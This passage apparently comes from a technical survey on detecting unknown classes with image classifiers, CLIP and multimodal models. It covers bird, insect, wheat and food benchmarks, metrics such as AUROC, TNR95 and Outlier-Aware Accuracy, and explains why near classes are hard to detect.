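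MCM = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Both scores use only the known names. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add names for possible unknowns. For a bird dataset, they give a language model (GPT-3.5) the list of known species and ask for 500 other bird species. They call the method EOE. The softmax runs over both lists, and the score is

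EOE = (highest probability of a known name) − β · (highest probability of an added name)

with β = 0.25. Suppose the known names are cardinal and blue jay, and the language model adds eastern bluebird. The similarities in this example are made up:

| Photograph | Cardinal | Blue jay | Eastern bluebird | MCM | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay (known) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.520 | 0.265 |
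| Blue grosbeak (unknown) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.520 | 0.251 |

MCM can't separate the two photographs because "blue jay" outscores "cardinal" by the same margin in both. EOE gives the grosbeak photograph a lower score because it best matches the added name, "bluebird". The added name doesn't have to be correct. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, EOE rejected photographs of steam locomotives because they matched the added name "submarine".

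### CLIP on fine-grained splits

Cao and colleagues split four datasets at random into known and unknown halves. These are the AUROC figures:

| Score | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Food | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 67.5% | 68.7% | 91.8% | 84.9% |
| Highest similarity | 73.0% | 74.8% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| EOE | 73.4% | 71.6% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| EOE with the true names of the unknown classes | 81.4% | 83.7% | 97.8% | 95.6% |

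EOE beats MCM on every dataset, but it is only slightly better than the highest similarity on birds and three points worse on cars. When the known classes are all 200 CUB species and the unknowns are scenes, textures and plants, EOE reaches 99.96% and MCM 98.7%, so the gap between near and far unknowns is at least as large as it is for ordinary classifiers.

The last row shows how well CLIP could do if it were given the names of all the unknown classes in advance. Even then, it ranks almost one in five pairs of known and unknown birds incorrectly. Missing names are therefore only part of the problem, and CLIP also struggles to tell the species apart.

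Some of the names from the language model probably match held-out classes. The pet dataset has 18 known breeds and 19 unknown ones, so a list of 500 additional breeds is likely to include most of the unknown ones. The same may be true of many CUB species, which are mostly well-known North American birds. The method thus benefits from the language model's ability to name existing species, which doesn't extend to species that nobody has described.

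#### Unknown means absent from the list

CLIP's training data probably includes captioned photographs of most bird species in CUB. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, searched that data for test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and nine datasets had none. This suggests that few test images were copied into the training data, but it does not show which species are new to the model. The training data could include hundreds of photographs of blue grosbeaks but none of the ones in CUB.

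In these tests, an unknown class is therefore one whose name is missing from the user's list. This is a reasonable test for some applications. If a moth survey uses a regional checklist and an introduced species from another continent turns up, it's an advantage that the model has seen it before. But a species new to science has no captioned photographs to learn from, so a good score on CUB is weak evidence that CLIP would detect it.

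Wang and colleagues explicitly adopt a similar definition in DeepTaxon, the system that compares a photograph with a reference collection. They count a species as novel if the collection lacks enough evidence to identify it, whatever the model saw during training. In their training examples, the correct answer is to reject all the candidates if the search fails to retrieve the right species, even when the collection contains it.

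CLIP also has trouble with images that differ from typical web photographs. *COOkeD* (2025) finds that zero-shot CLIP is generally stronger on far unknowns, while an ordinary classifier can be strong on near ones. On close-up texture images, CLIP was very poor at detecting near unknowns, and a small ResNet-18 trained on textures did much better.

#### Checking the parts of a bird

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single vector for the whole image hides small differences. Their method, CoOD, uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, such as a bird's head and wings. It then locates each part in the photograph, blurs everything else and measures how well the result matches the text for that part. The first score is the average match over all parts multiplied by the probability of the class. The second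 compares the arrangement of the parts with that in a small set of training images. CoOD's final score is a weighted sum of the two.

They use their own CUB split, so the results aren't comparable with those of Cao and colleagues. Half of the species in each bird group are known. The unknowns are the other half, plus species that belong to no group. Some of these ungrouped species may be easier to detect because they have no close relative among the known birds.

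| Detector | AUROC | TNR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 75.4% | 27.0% |
| Highest similarity | 77.5% | 28.8% |
| EOE | 77.8% | 27.0% |
| CoOD with part texts but no search for the parts | 92.1% | 68.3% |
| CoOD | 95.2% | 77.3% |
| CoOD with added names for unknowns | 96.4% | 81.6% |

EOE again does about as well as the highest similarity. Liu and colleagues also reran four methods from 2025, including COOkeD, which scored between 67.5% and 76.8%. CoOD scores far higher than all of them and misses fewer than a quarter of the new birds at the usual threshold.

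It is less clear why the method works so well. Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that each additional part provides more evidence, so averaging over many parts should reduce errors. But when they varied the number of parts, using CUB's own part annotations, most of the benefit came from the first part. AUROC rose from 75.4% with no parts to 95.8% with one and 96.6% with four. Locating the parts isn't essential either, since matching the part texts against the whole image achieves 17 of the 20 points of improvement over MCM.

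The part texts may give CLIP details that a species name doesn't convey, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a version that learns the parts from image regions instead of text still reached about 93%. The full method is also slow. It processed 1.5 images per second in the paper's tests, compared with 89 for MCM and 85 for the version that doesn't locate the parts.

Training the prompt is another way to adapt CLIP. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it adjusts on a few labelled images per class. *FA* (Lu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) extends this by making the trained prompt compete with a frozen copy of the original, so that it must learn more about the known classes than their names convey. On the CUB split of Liu and colleagues, CoOp raised the AUROC of MCM from 75.4% to 80.4% and of CoOD from 95.2% to 98.1%. This training requires photographs of the known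 species, so the adapted methods are no longer zero-shot.

### Asking multimodal models to name an insect or abstain

General-purpose multimodal models are trained on even more of the web than CLIP, and their developers rarely publish a list of the training images. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi and colleagues (2025) therefore used new insect photographs, which are unlikely to be in any training set. Field experts took the photographs in Ecuador, Brazil and Panama, mostly at light traps. Only specimens that image-recognition tools could not match to a known species counted as potentially novel.

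Chiranjeevi and colleagues call a species "novel" if models have probably seen few or no labelled images of it, whether or not it is new to science. The first version of the benchmark has 237 images of 100 novel species and 200 iNaturalist images of 100 known ones. Twelve models had to name the order, family, genus and species of each insect and answer "Unknown" where they were unsure.

Discovery accuracy on novel species, which mostly measures how often a model declines to name the species, ranged from 55% to 88%. Claude 3 Opus, Grok 2 Vision and Llama 4 Maverick tied for the top score of 87.76%, but they also declined to name 95% to 100% of the known insects. Claude 3 Opus never named a known species, so 87.76%, or 208 of 237 images, appears to be the score for always answering "Unknown".

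The other 29 images probably show the 12 novel species for which experts could provide a name, where the scoring would expect an answer. On this assumption, it is possible to calculate the score of a model that ignores the image and names a species at random moments, but as often as the real model does on known insects:

| Model | Known insects given a species name | Discovery accuracy, novel insects | Expected if the model ignored the image |
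|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.5% | 81.4% | 69.3% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% | 41.7% |

By this measure, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the best at telling novel insects from known ones, beating random abstention by about 16 points. GPT-4.1 has the lowest discovery accuracy of the twelve models but still shows a clear ability to tell the two groups apart, unlike Claude 3 Opus.

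The models could rarely identify even the species that the benchmark treats as known. Several models almost always identified the order correctly, but none had an F1 score above 3% for species (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of insects it finds). GPT-4.1 gave a species name for 61% of the known insects, but its species F1 was zero. Answering "unknown" would often have better reflected what a model could identify, but the benchmark counts that answer as an error on known species.

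Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned to replace a quarter of the images every three months so that new models could not learn the test. The *TerraIncognita* project page showed no later results in August 2025, and no rerun with newer models seems to have appeared since. The published scores are therefore for models several generations old.

#### Tests of newer models

Lawrence and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on birds. Their RealBirdID benchmark contains 3,253 photographs that the iNaturalist community could identify only to genus, for example because the bird's song is needed to tell the species apart or a branch hides the relevant markings. The right response is to abstain because the photograph doesn't show enough, not because the species is new.

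The benchmark also has 31,885 identifiable photographs of 3,442 species. GPT-5 named the correct species in 10.4% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.7%. To measure abstention, Lawrence and colleagues varied a threshold on each model's confidence and calculated an area similar to AUROC, where guessing scores 50%. Both models scored between 44% and 46%, so they were no less confident on photographs that nobody could identify. Restricting the choice to species that occur at the location made naming much easier for all models but made abstention worse for the multimodal ones.

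The wording of the question had a large effect on how often models abstained. Qwen2.5-VL abstained on 15% of the unidentifiable photographs when asked ordinary questions and on 67% when instructed to refuse if unsure. InternVL3's abstention rate could vary from about 3% to 23% between phrasings with the same meaning. *TerraIncognita* used one fixed prompt, so some of the differences between the models it tested may reflect how each responded to that wording.

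*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) covers more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and uses images from CUB and iNat2021. Its species questions ask for a name, either freely or from a list of options, and don't offer "unknown" as a possible answer. They therefore test how well a model recognises species, but not whether it would notice a new one.

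## Separating new classes from changed image conditions

People call a bird classifier "robust" for at least three different abilities. It may reject species it wasn't trained on, still identify blue jays correctly at dusk, in fog or in a drawing, or resist manipulation, such as when someone alters the pixels of a blue jay photograph so that the classifier labels it "cardinal".

Held-out-class tests measure only how well a classifier rejects new species. The known birds in such a test come from the same collection as the training photographs, so the score does not measure how well the classifier handles known birds in poor light. These tests also do not include images designed to fool the classifier.

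### What a car changes besides the class

Tests with unrelated datasets have a different limitation, because a photograph of a car differs from one of a bird in background, camera and framing as well as subject.

| | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known species | Blue jay from the bird dataset | Blue jay at dusk or in a drawing |
| Anything else | Held-out species from the bird dataset | Car from another dataset |

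A cross-dataset test that compares photos of blue jays with photos of cars changes both the class and the image conditions. A detector could get a perfect score by detecting tarmac in the background. It would wrongly flag a blue jay on a road as out-of-distribution, but the test contains no such picture. The two changes can be tested separately by using held-out bird species photographed under roughly the same conditions, and drawings of blue jays, which change only the image conditions.

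Ahmed and Courville's pixel detector showed that low-level cues can be enough to pass cross-dataset tests. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found traces of such cues in a network's activations. They trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation in each of its four blocks of layers. In the early blocks, which respond mostly to edges and textures, images of the other six classes produced nearly the same activations as known images, and they differed only in later blocks. House numbers differed greatly from known images in the early blocks but less in later ones. A detector that reads the early layers could therefore reject house numbers by texture alone.

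Training methods can also affect the two kinds of test differently. When Wang and colleagues added Mixup to the training of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average AUROC of MLS on six outside datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. On four tests with held-out classes, the average barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.7%.

### Separate tests for the two kinds of shift

Wang and colleagues describe each image by two sets of attributes. Semantic attributes determine the class, while covariate attributes can vary freely without changing it. For a bird classifier, beak shape is semantic and the branch under the bird is covariate. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the semantic attributes Y_S between training and testing, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the covariate attributes Y_C:

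p_test(Y_S) ≠ p_train(Y_S)

p_test(Y_C) ≠ p_train(Y_C)

Which set an attribute belongs in depends on the labels. Colour helps define many bird species, but a car's colour doesn't change its model.

For classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they propose a separate test for each shift. The Semantic Shift Benchmark provides the new classes. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R provide the changed conditions and contain only known classes. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions of varying strength to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

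AUROC has a different meaning on these two collections. It measures how reliably the detector separates altered images of known classes from ordinary ones. A high value is good for a user who wants a warning about unusual conditions and bad for one who wants the object named anyway. These are the figures for a ResNet-50 with standard training:

| Score | New classes, easy / hard | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
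|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.2 / 75.0 | 64.6 | 80.5 |
| MLS | 80.3 / 75.1 | 67.9 | 86.7 |
| Energy | 79.8 / 75.0 | 68.1 | 87.0 |

With MLS, an artistic rendition of a known object scores lower than an ordinary photograph in 87% of pairs, while a photograph of a hard new class does so in only 75%. A threshold strict enough to catch most hard new classes would therefore probably also flag most drawings and paintings of known classes.

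MSP, MLS and energy perform almost equally well on new classes, but MLS and energy are more sensitive to changed image conditions. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage and recommend both scores. The same sensitivity would be a drawback for a museum that wanted a classifier to name the animals in its paintings.

### Known birds against new backgrounds

Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto backgrounds from Places, comes closest to showing how detectors treat known species in new conditions. Wang and colleagues trained a network on all CUB species and reduced its features to two dimensions for plotting. The pasted birds had smaller features than ordinary CUB photographs. MLS and energy scores tend to be low when features are small, so a detector using either score would probably treat these known species as less familiar. However, the plot doesn't show how many birds a detector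 would reject, and artificial edges around the pasted birds may contribute to the effect.

The paper also reports AUROC on Waterbirds for a network trained on the 100 known species of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. MLS scores 81.9% on an "easy" part and 75.2% on a "hard" part. The paper describes Waterbirds as familiar categories in new contexts, but the benchmark divides only held-out species into easy and hard. The Waterbirds images may therefore include new species, in which case the scores don't measure how often detectors wrongly reject known ones.

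A clearer test would set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary photographs of known species, then count how many photographs of the same species it rejects in fog, at night or against new backgrounds. Some of these rejections would be useful, because classifiers misname more images in difficult conditions, as Jain and colleagues found with moths in camera traps. A rejection would be a mistake only if the classifier would have named the species correctly.

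### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

AUROC ignores this distinction, so Wang and colleagues introduce a measure that takes it into account. Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA) counts two outcomes as correct at a given threshold:

- the detector accepts an image, and the classifier names it correctly;
- the detector rejects an image from the shifted set, and the classifier would have misnamed it.

OAA is the number of correct outcomes divided by the number of images. Suppose a test has four ordinary and four blurred photographs of known birds:

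| Photograph | Detector score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | Right |
| Ordinary | 8 | Right |
| Ordinary | 7 | Right |
| Blurred | 6 | Right |
| Ordinary | 5 | Wrong |
| Blurred | 4 | Right |
| Blurred | 3 | Wrong |
| Blurred | 2 | Wrong |

The result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Accepted and named correctly | Blurred, misnamed and rejected | OAA |
|---|---|---|---|
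| 1 (accept everything) | 5 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 87.5% |
| 6.5 | 3 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 10 (reject everything) | 0 | 2 | 25% |

A threshold of 6.5 rejects every blurred photograph, which would be ideal for detecting blur. OAA is higher at 3.5 because the classifier can still name two of the blurred birds. However, OAA counts the misnamed ordinary photograph as an error at every threshold, even though rejecting it would be sensible.

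The same rule works for new classes. The classifier can never name them correctly, so the detector should always reject them.

Wang and colleagues compare methods by averaging OAA over many thresholds. With standard training, MSP scores 0.661, MLS 0.658 and energy 0.655. AUROC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R ranks them in the reverse order, but the differences are tiny. The average also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that reject almost everything, so OAA at a well-chosen threshold would be more informative.

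### Manipulated images

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) classes deliberate image manipulation as a form of covariate shift, because the true class stays the same. Unlike fog or blur, the manipulation is chosen for its effect on the network. A manipulated image can look almost identical to the original but produce very different activations.

Jaziri and colleagues compared how several detectors score different kinds of unusual images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Manipulated and flipped CIFAR-10 images scored closer to ordinary ones than butterflies and handwritten digits did. Each kind scored differently from the known images, but the kinds overlapped heavily with one another, so one could tell from a low score that an image was unusual but not why.

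The DISC paper proves that, under mild conditions, every detector that reduces an image to one number will fail to distinguish some new classes from some changes in image conditions. Suppose a detector gives a score of 4 both to some blurred photos of blue jays and to some photos of new species. A camera that sends only those blurred photos and another that sends only those photos of new species would produce identical scores, but the first camera's lens needs cleaning, while the second camera's photos need an expert to identify the birds. DISC keeps several statistics from different stages of a diffusion model's denoising process and uses them to classify the type of shift.

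A high AUROC on held-out classes is not evidence that a detector resists manipulation. An attacker can keep changing an image until the detector accepts it, and images of new species are not adapted to the detector in this way.

### Outlier exposure on small and large benchmarks

Outlier exposure (OE) was the best training method in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The table shows average AUROC with MLS. The held-out tests also include one based on TinyImageNet.

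| Training | Six outside datasets | Four held-out-class tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| ARPL variant | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| OE | 98.6% | 93.6% |

Even here, OE lowered AUROC by one point on TinyImageNet, though it raised AUROC by four to seven points on the three held-out tests whose known classes came from CIFAR-10.

For the larger benchmark, they tried two sources of outliers, scenes from Places and general photographs from YFCC15M. This table gives AUROC with MLS, on the easy and hard splits where the benchmark has both:

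| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | New ImageNet classes | New birds | New cars | New aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
| ARPL variant | 63.9 | 82.8 | 79.9 / 74.6 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| OE with Places | 61.8 | 80.5 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 |
| OE with YFCC15M | 64.1 | 82.0 | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 84.0 / 71.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

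OE does worse than standard training on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that it struggles at scale, but their results suggest that it has trouble with narrow known classes instead. The large losses are on birds, cars and aircraft, which have only a few thousand training images each. OE with YFCC15M lowers AUROC on easy new aircraft by 16 points. On ImageNet, by far the largest dataset in the table, OE with Places has the best scores on new classes.

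Their own analysis of the cause also points away from scale. They measured how far the test images lie from the training outliers in feature space:

D = (1 / NK) · Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, aᵢₖ)

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of one of N test images, aᵢ₁ to aᵢ_K are its K nearest outliers, and d is the distance between two vectors. OE detected test sets with a small D better than those with a large D. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the nearest neighbours of texture and scene images were outliers, so the network had in effect trained on similar images. On the larger benchmark, this was often not the case.

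Chen and colleagues' moth experiments later supported this explanation, because related moths were more useful than unrelated objects as outliers for detecting new moths. But OE with related moths still did worse than a network trained without outliers in two of the three regions, so closeness alone isn't enough.

### Food on a blue background

*ICONIC-444* removes most differences in imaging between known and unknown classes. The dataset contains 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small objects, 387 of them food. A sorting machine drops the objects one by one past a camera, in front of a blue backlight. The researchers recorded one class at a time, cleaned the machine after each recording and checked the lighting and camera against a white reference target. Each image shows a different object. The researchers manually checked 63,936 images and found 25 with unexpected contents.

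They also tested whether the background gives the class away, using a task with seven kinds of almond product:

| Training images | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with a plain background | Accuracy with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 91.4% | 14.0% |
| Plain background | 95.8% | 95.0% | 14.0% |
| Object covered | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14% accuracy. The network given only backgrounds had the same accuracy on all three versions, so it had probably learned to predict the same class for every image. Tests on wheat gave similar results.

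Some incidental cues may remain. The crops range from 256 to 1,024 pixels across, depending on the size of a class's objects, and all are resized to 256 pixels. A detector might use the resulting differences in sharpness between classes. The lighting is designed for food, so glass and other non-food objects can show reflections or overexposure.

#### Twelve varieties of wheat

One of the four tasks is to distinguish 12 varieties of wheat, which the researchers themselves could not tell apart by eye. A ResNet-18 trained on 83,200 images did so with 94.7% accuracy. The unknowns for this task come in four groups:

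| Group | Contents | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 375 other food classes | 187,500 |
| Far | 51 non-food classes, such as glass and stones | 25,500 |
| Extreme | Photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and a texture dataset | 102,100 |
| Synthetic | 25 kinds of generated image, such as noise, stripes and plain colours | 12,500 |

All 12 wheat varieties are known classes, so the task has no held-out wheat. The near group includes similar grains such as rye and barley, but also beans, coffee and sweets. This makes it broader than a group of held-out bird species, and probably easier to detect.

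The next table gives AUROC for seven of the 22 detectors in *ICONIC-444*, averaged over all four tasks and two types of network:

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| ViM | 85.5% | 93.6% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.3% | 92.5% | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| MSP | 79.9% | 85.9% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| SCALE | 79.5% | 86.7% | 76.8% | 74.5% |
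| MLS | 78.3% | 85.1% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 84.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

Near unknowns remain the hardest for GRAM, ViM and nearest neighbour, even though the camera and background are the same for near and far objects. Differences in imaging therefore can't be the only reason near classes are hard to detect. For MLS and energy, however, AUROC is lowest on the extreme and synthetic images.

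By TNR95, however, near unknowns are still a little harder than extreme ones, since MLS rejects 41% of near unknowns and 45% of extreme ones. The low AUROC on extreme images means that many of the ones MLS accepts score higher than typical known food.

Throwing away 5% of good produce is also too much for a food sorter, so the researchers report results for a threshold that accepts 99% of known images. At this threshold, GRAM misses 55% of near unknowns and MSP misses 88%.

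Some strange failures don't show up in the group averages. On the almond task, at the usual 95% threshold, GRAM accepted 93% of rye flakes, which at least resemble pieces of almond, but it also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

One test of changed image conditions added noise at five strengths to the almond task's test images. Most detectors got worse as the noise increased, but the nearest-neighbour detector improved on far, extreme and synthetic unknowns at the two highest levels.

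### Distant images that pass as familiar

The makers of the dataset later published separate results for wheat. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compare the wheat task with one that has 324 known food classes. The AUROC figures below are for a ResNet-18 and give equal weight to near, far and extreme unknowns:

| Detector | 12 wheat varieties | 324 food classes |
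|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| ViM | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| MSP | 39.9% | 90.6% |
| MLS | 26.1% | 93.7% |
| Energy | 26.1% | 94.1% |

On wheat, MLS is much worse than guessing. In about three out of four pairs, it gives the unknown object a higher familiarity score than the wheat grain. But with 324 food classes, MLS is nine points better than ViM.

A likely reason is that the wheat network had to learn only the small differences between grains. Its training never required a low logit for a forest or a striped pattern. The network with 324 classes had to tell nuts from pasta and beans, so its features respond to a wider range of differences. Long and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results with dog breeds.

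The results also contradict the assumption behind MLS that unfamiliar images produce smaller features. FeatNorm, which uses the size of the features in one block of the network, had an average AUROC of only 2.5% on extreme images across the four tasks with the ResNet-18. Photographs of forests or buildings nearly always produced larger features than the known food. This may be because a single grain on a plain background has few edges, while a forest fills the image with them.

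CLIP also failed on distant images. For the almond task in *ICONIC-444*, MCM had an AUROC of 44% on near unknowns, 38% on far, 23% on extreme and 10% on synthetic ones. With standard prompts, CLIP named only 20% of the almond products correctly. Close-up crops from a sorting machine are probably rare on the web, so CLIP's training data may have included fewer images like the known ones than like many of the unknown ones.

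#### Handwritten digits and ImageNet classifiers

Such failures can occur even with large, varied training sets. Krumpl and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on handwritten digits from MNIST. Each cell gives AUROC on the hard new classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, then on the digits. Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

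| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.3 / 78.4 | 71.8 / 90.3 | 74.2 / 42.8 |
| MLS | 65.6 / 62.0 | 70.4 / 86.3 | 73.7 / 33.0 |
| Energy | 54.1 / 16.5 | 68.2 / 77.1 | 66.9 / 16.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 70.4 / 99.8 | 68.6 / 94.5 | 64.6 / 97.2 |

With ViT-B/16, MSP is the best of the four detectors on hard new classes, but it usually rates digits as more familiar than real ImageNet photographs. The Mahalanobis detector performs worst on the new classes but detects almost all the digits. With Swin-T, all four detect the digits more easily than the new classes, so the failures depend on the network as well as the detector.

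Performance also depends on how the network was trained. On the hard new classes, MLS reaches 75.1% with the ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues and 65.6% with the one used here. The recommendation of MLS and energy as generally reliable scores therefore doesn't hold for every network or, as the wheat results show, for every set of known classes.

The hard new classes are difficult partly because of their labels. Among the unknown images that their detector had confidently accepted as known, Krumpl and colleagues found a photograph labelled "black olives" that showed a pizza, a known ImageNet class. The sorting-machine images avoid such cases because their classes are strictly separated.

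### Combining early and late layers

The detector that accepted the pizza, PRISM, uses layers from the whole depth of the network, so that it can react to unfamiliar textures as well as unfamiliar objects. It works in four steps:

1. Average the features of each chosen layer over all positions in the image, scale each result to length 1 and join them into one long vector z.
2. Find the 512 directions in which z varies most across the known training images.
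3. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average within these directions (s_proj) and the squared length of the part of z − μ that lies outside them (s_res), where μ is the average of z over the known training images.
4. Multiply the two and change the sign, so that familiar images get high scores:

S(x) = −s_proj · s_res

An image that fits the usual directions but resembles no known class gets a large s_proj, while one with features that known images rarely show gets a large s_res. PRISM needs no examples of unknown images.

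On the sorting-machine images, PRISM's AUROC for extreme unknowns is 100.0% with all three types of network that Krumpl and colleagues tested. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, it is 99.6% on handwritten digits. Its average AUROC over ten sets of known classes from everyday, medical and industrial images is 93.9%, compared with 89.1% for the next-best method.

Near unknowns are still the hardest group for PRISM in the food tasks, with AUROC between 87% and 91%. On the hard new ImageNet classes, PRISM reaches only 68.8% with the ResNet-50, while a relative version of the Mahalanobis detector reaches 75.5%. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns, PRISM scores 70.6% and MLS 79.2%. Using early layers thus solves the problem of distant images on these tests but can make a detector worse at recognising new classes that share textures and backgrounds with the known ones.

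## Why near classes are harder to detect

A threshold can separate known from unknown images only to the extent that their scores differ. When the unknown images come from held-out classes, the two sets of scores overlap heavily on almost every benchmark. The score may discard information that would distinguish the images, the network may never have extracted that information, or the photograph may not contain it, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

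### Two overlapping curves

A simple model shows how much overlap lies behind a given AUROC or TNR95. Suppose the scores of known and unknown images follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, measured as one standard deviation, and their means lie d widths apart. The difference between a random known score and a random unknown one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The known image therefore scores higher with probability

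AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images lies 1.645 widths below their mean, so

TNR95 = Φ(d − 1.645)

The table applies this to MSP on the random bird splits of Zhang and colleagues, finding d from each AUROC and then using d to predict TNR95.

| Unknown images | AUROC | d | Predicted TNR95 | Observed TNR95 |
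|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 93.4% | 2.13 | 69% | 68.7% |
| Fine-grained | 77.1% | 1.05 | 28% | 22.4% |

The new species are about half as far from the known species as the cars, aircraft and butterflies are. The shorter distance lowers AUROC by 16 points but TNR95 by 46 points. To reject 95% of new species at the same threshold, a detector would need a d of 3.29, which corresponds to an AUROC of 99%.

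The scores need not be normal as long as some order-preserving rescaling makes both distributions normal, because AUROC and TNR95 depend only on how the scores rank the images. Assuming that the two distributions are equally wide is a stronger assumption. The model fits both fine-grained figures if the scores of new species spread about 13% less than those of known species.

The model can also be badly wrong. It predicts a TNR95 of 25% from ViM's AUROC of 75.3% on new aircraft, but the observed figure was 7.3% because some known aircraft had very low scores. The model also treats all new species as one group, although some are easy to detect and others are nearly identical to a known species. Its main limitation is that it measures the overlap but doesn't explain what causes it.

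### Features a classifier has no reason to learn

Downy and hairy woodpeckers have almost the same plumage, and the hairy woodpecker's longer bill is one of the best ways to tell them apart. Suppose a classifier is trained on downy woodpeckers but not hairy ones. If no two species in its training set differ mainly in bill length, nothing in training requires its features to encode bill length, and it may produce the same features for both woodpeckers. No score computed from those features could then separate the two species.

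*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7% on dogs. The experiment by Long and colleagues with merged and separate dog breeds supports the same explanation for fine-grained classes.

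Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a mathematical argument. They describe training as minimising

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where x is the image, z its features and y its label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β is a constant. The first term penalises storing information about the image, and the second rewards information about the label. If all training images are X-rays, storing the fact that an image is an X-ray increases the first term without improving the second. The best features under this loss therefore omit it. The same reasoning applies to a bill measurement that doesn't help to name any known species.

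The proof assumes complete compression, which real networks don't achieve. It also assumes that the features all the images share are independent of those that separate their classes. Yang and colleagues tested the idea on medical, satellite and farm images. The table gives TNR95, converted from FPR95.

| Features | Unknowns from another domain | Unknowns from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, retrained on the known classes | 61.1% | 38.2% |
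| Pretrained network, left unchanged, with nearest neighbour | 99.1% | 20.3% |

The unchanged network keeps the features that separate an X-ray from other kinds of picture but lacks the detail to separate one medical class from another. Retraining adds some of that detail but weakens the broader features. Yang and colleagues therefore use the unchanged network to reject images from other domains and a retrained one to examine the others. This solves much of the problem of detecting far classes, but detecting near classes still depends on the ordinary detector.

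Feature loss can make both near and far classes harder to detect, so it can't by itself explain why near classes are harder. The network trained on 12 wheat varieties, for example, had trouble detecting even forests. But a car differs from a bird in so many ways that some of the remaining features will usually respond to the difference, while a new woodpecker may differ from the training birds in only one way.

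Training on more species might lead the network to use bill measurements, but training on more photographs of the same species would not. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 classes, either alone or with 80 auxiliary classes, and tested how well they detected the remaining ten as novel. Using the maximum logit over the original ten classes as the score in both cases, they found that the auxiliary classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. For a bird classifier, this would mean training on as many labelled species as possible, including ones that users never need to identify.

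Making known classes more compact is a less promising way to improve features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls images towards the centre of their class, made detection worse. SmoothOperator also made classes more compact but gained little on hard splits.

### Useful features that detectors don't know to use

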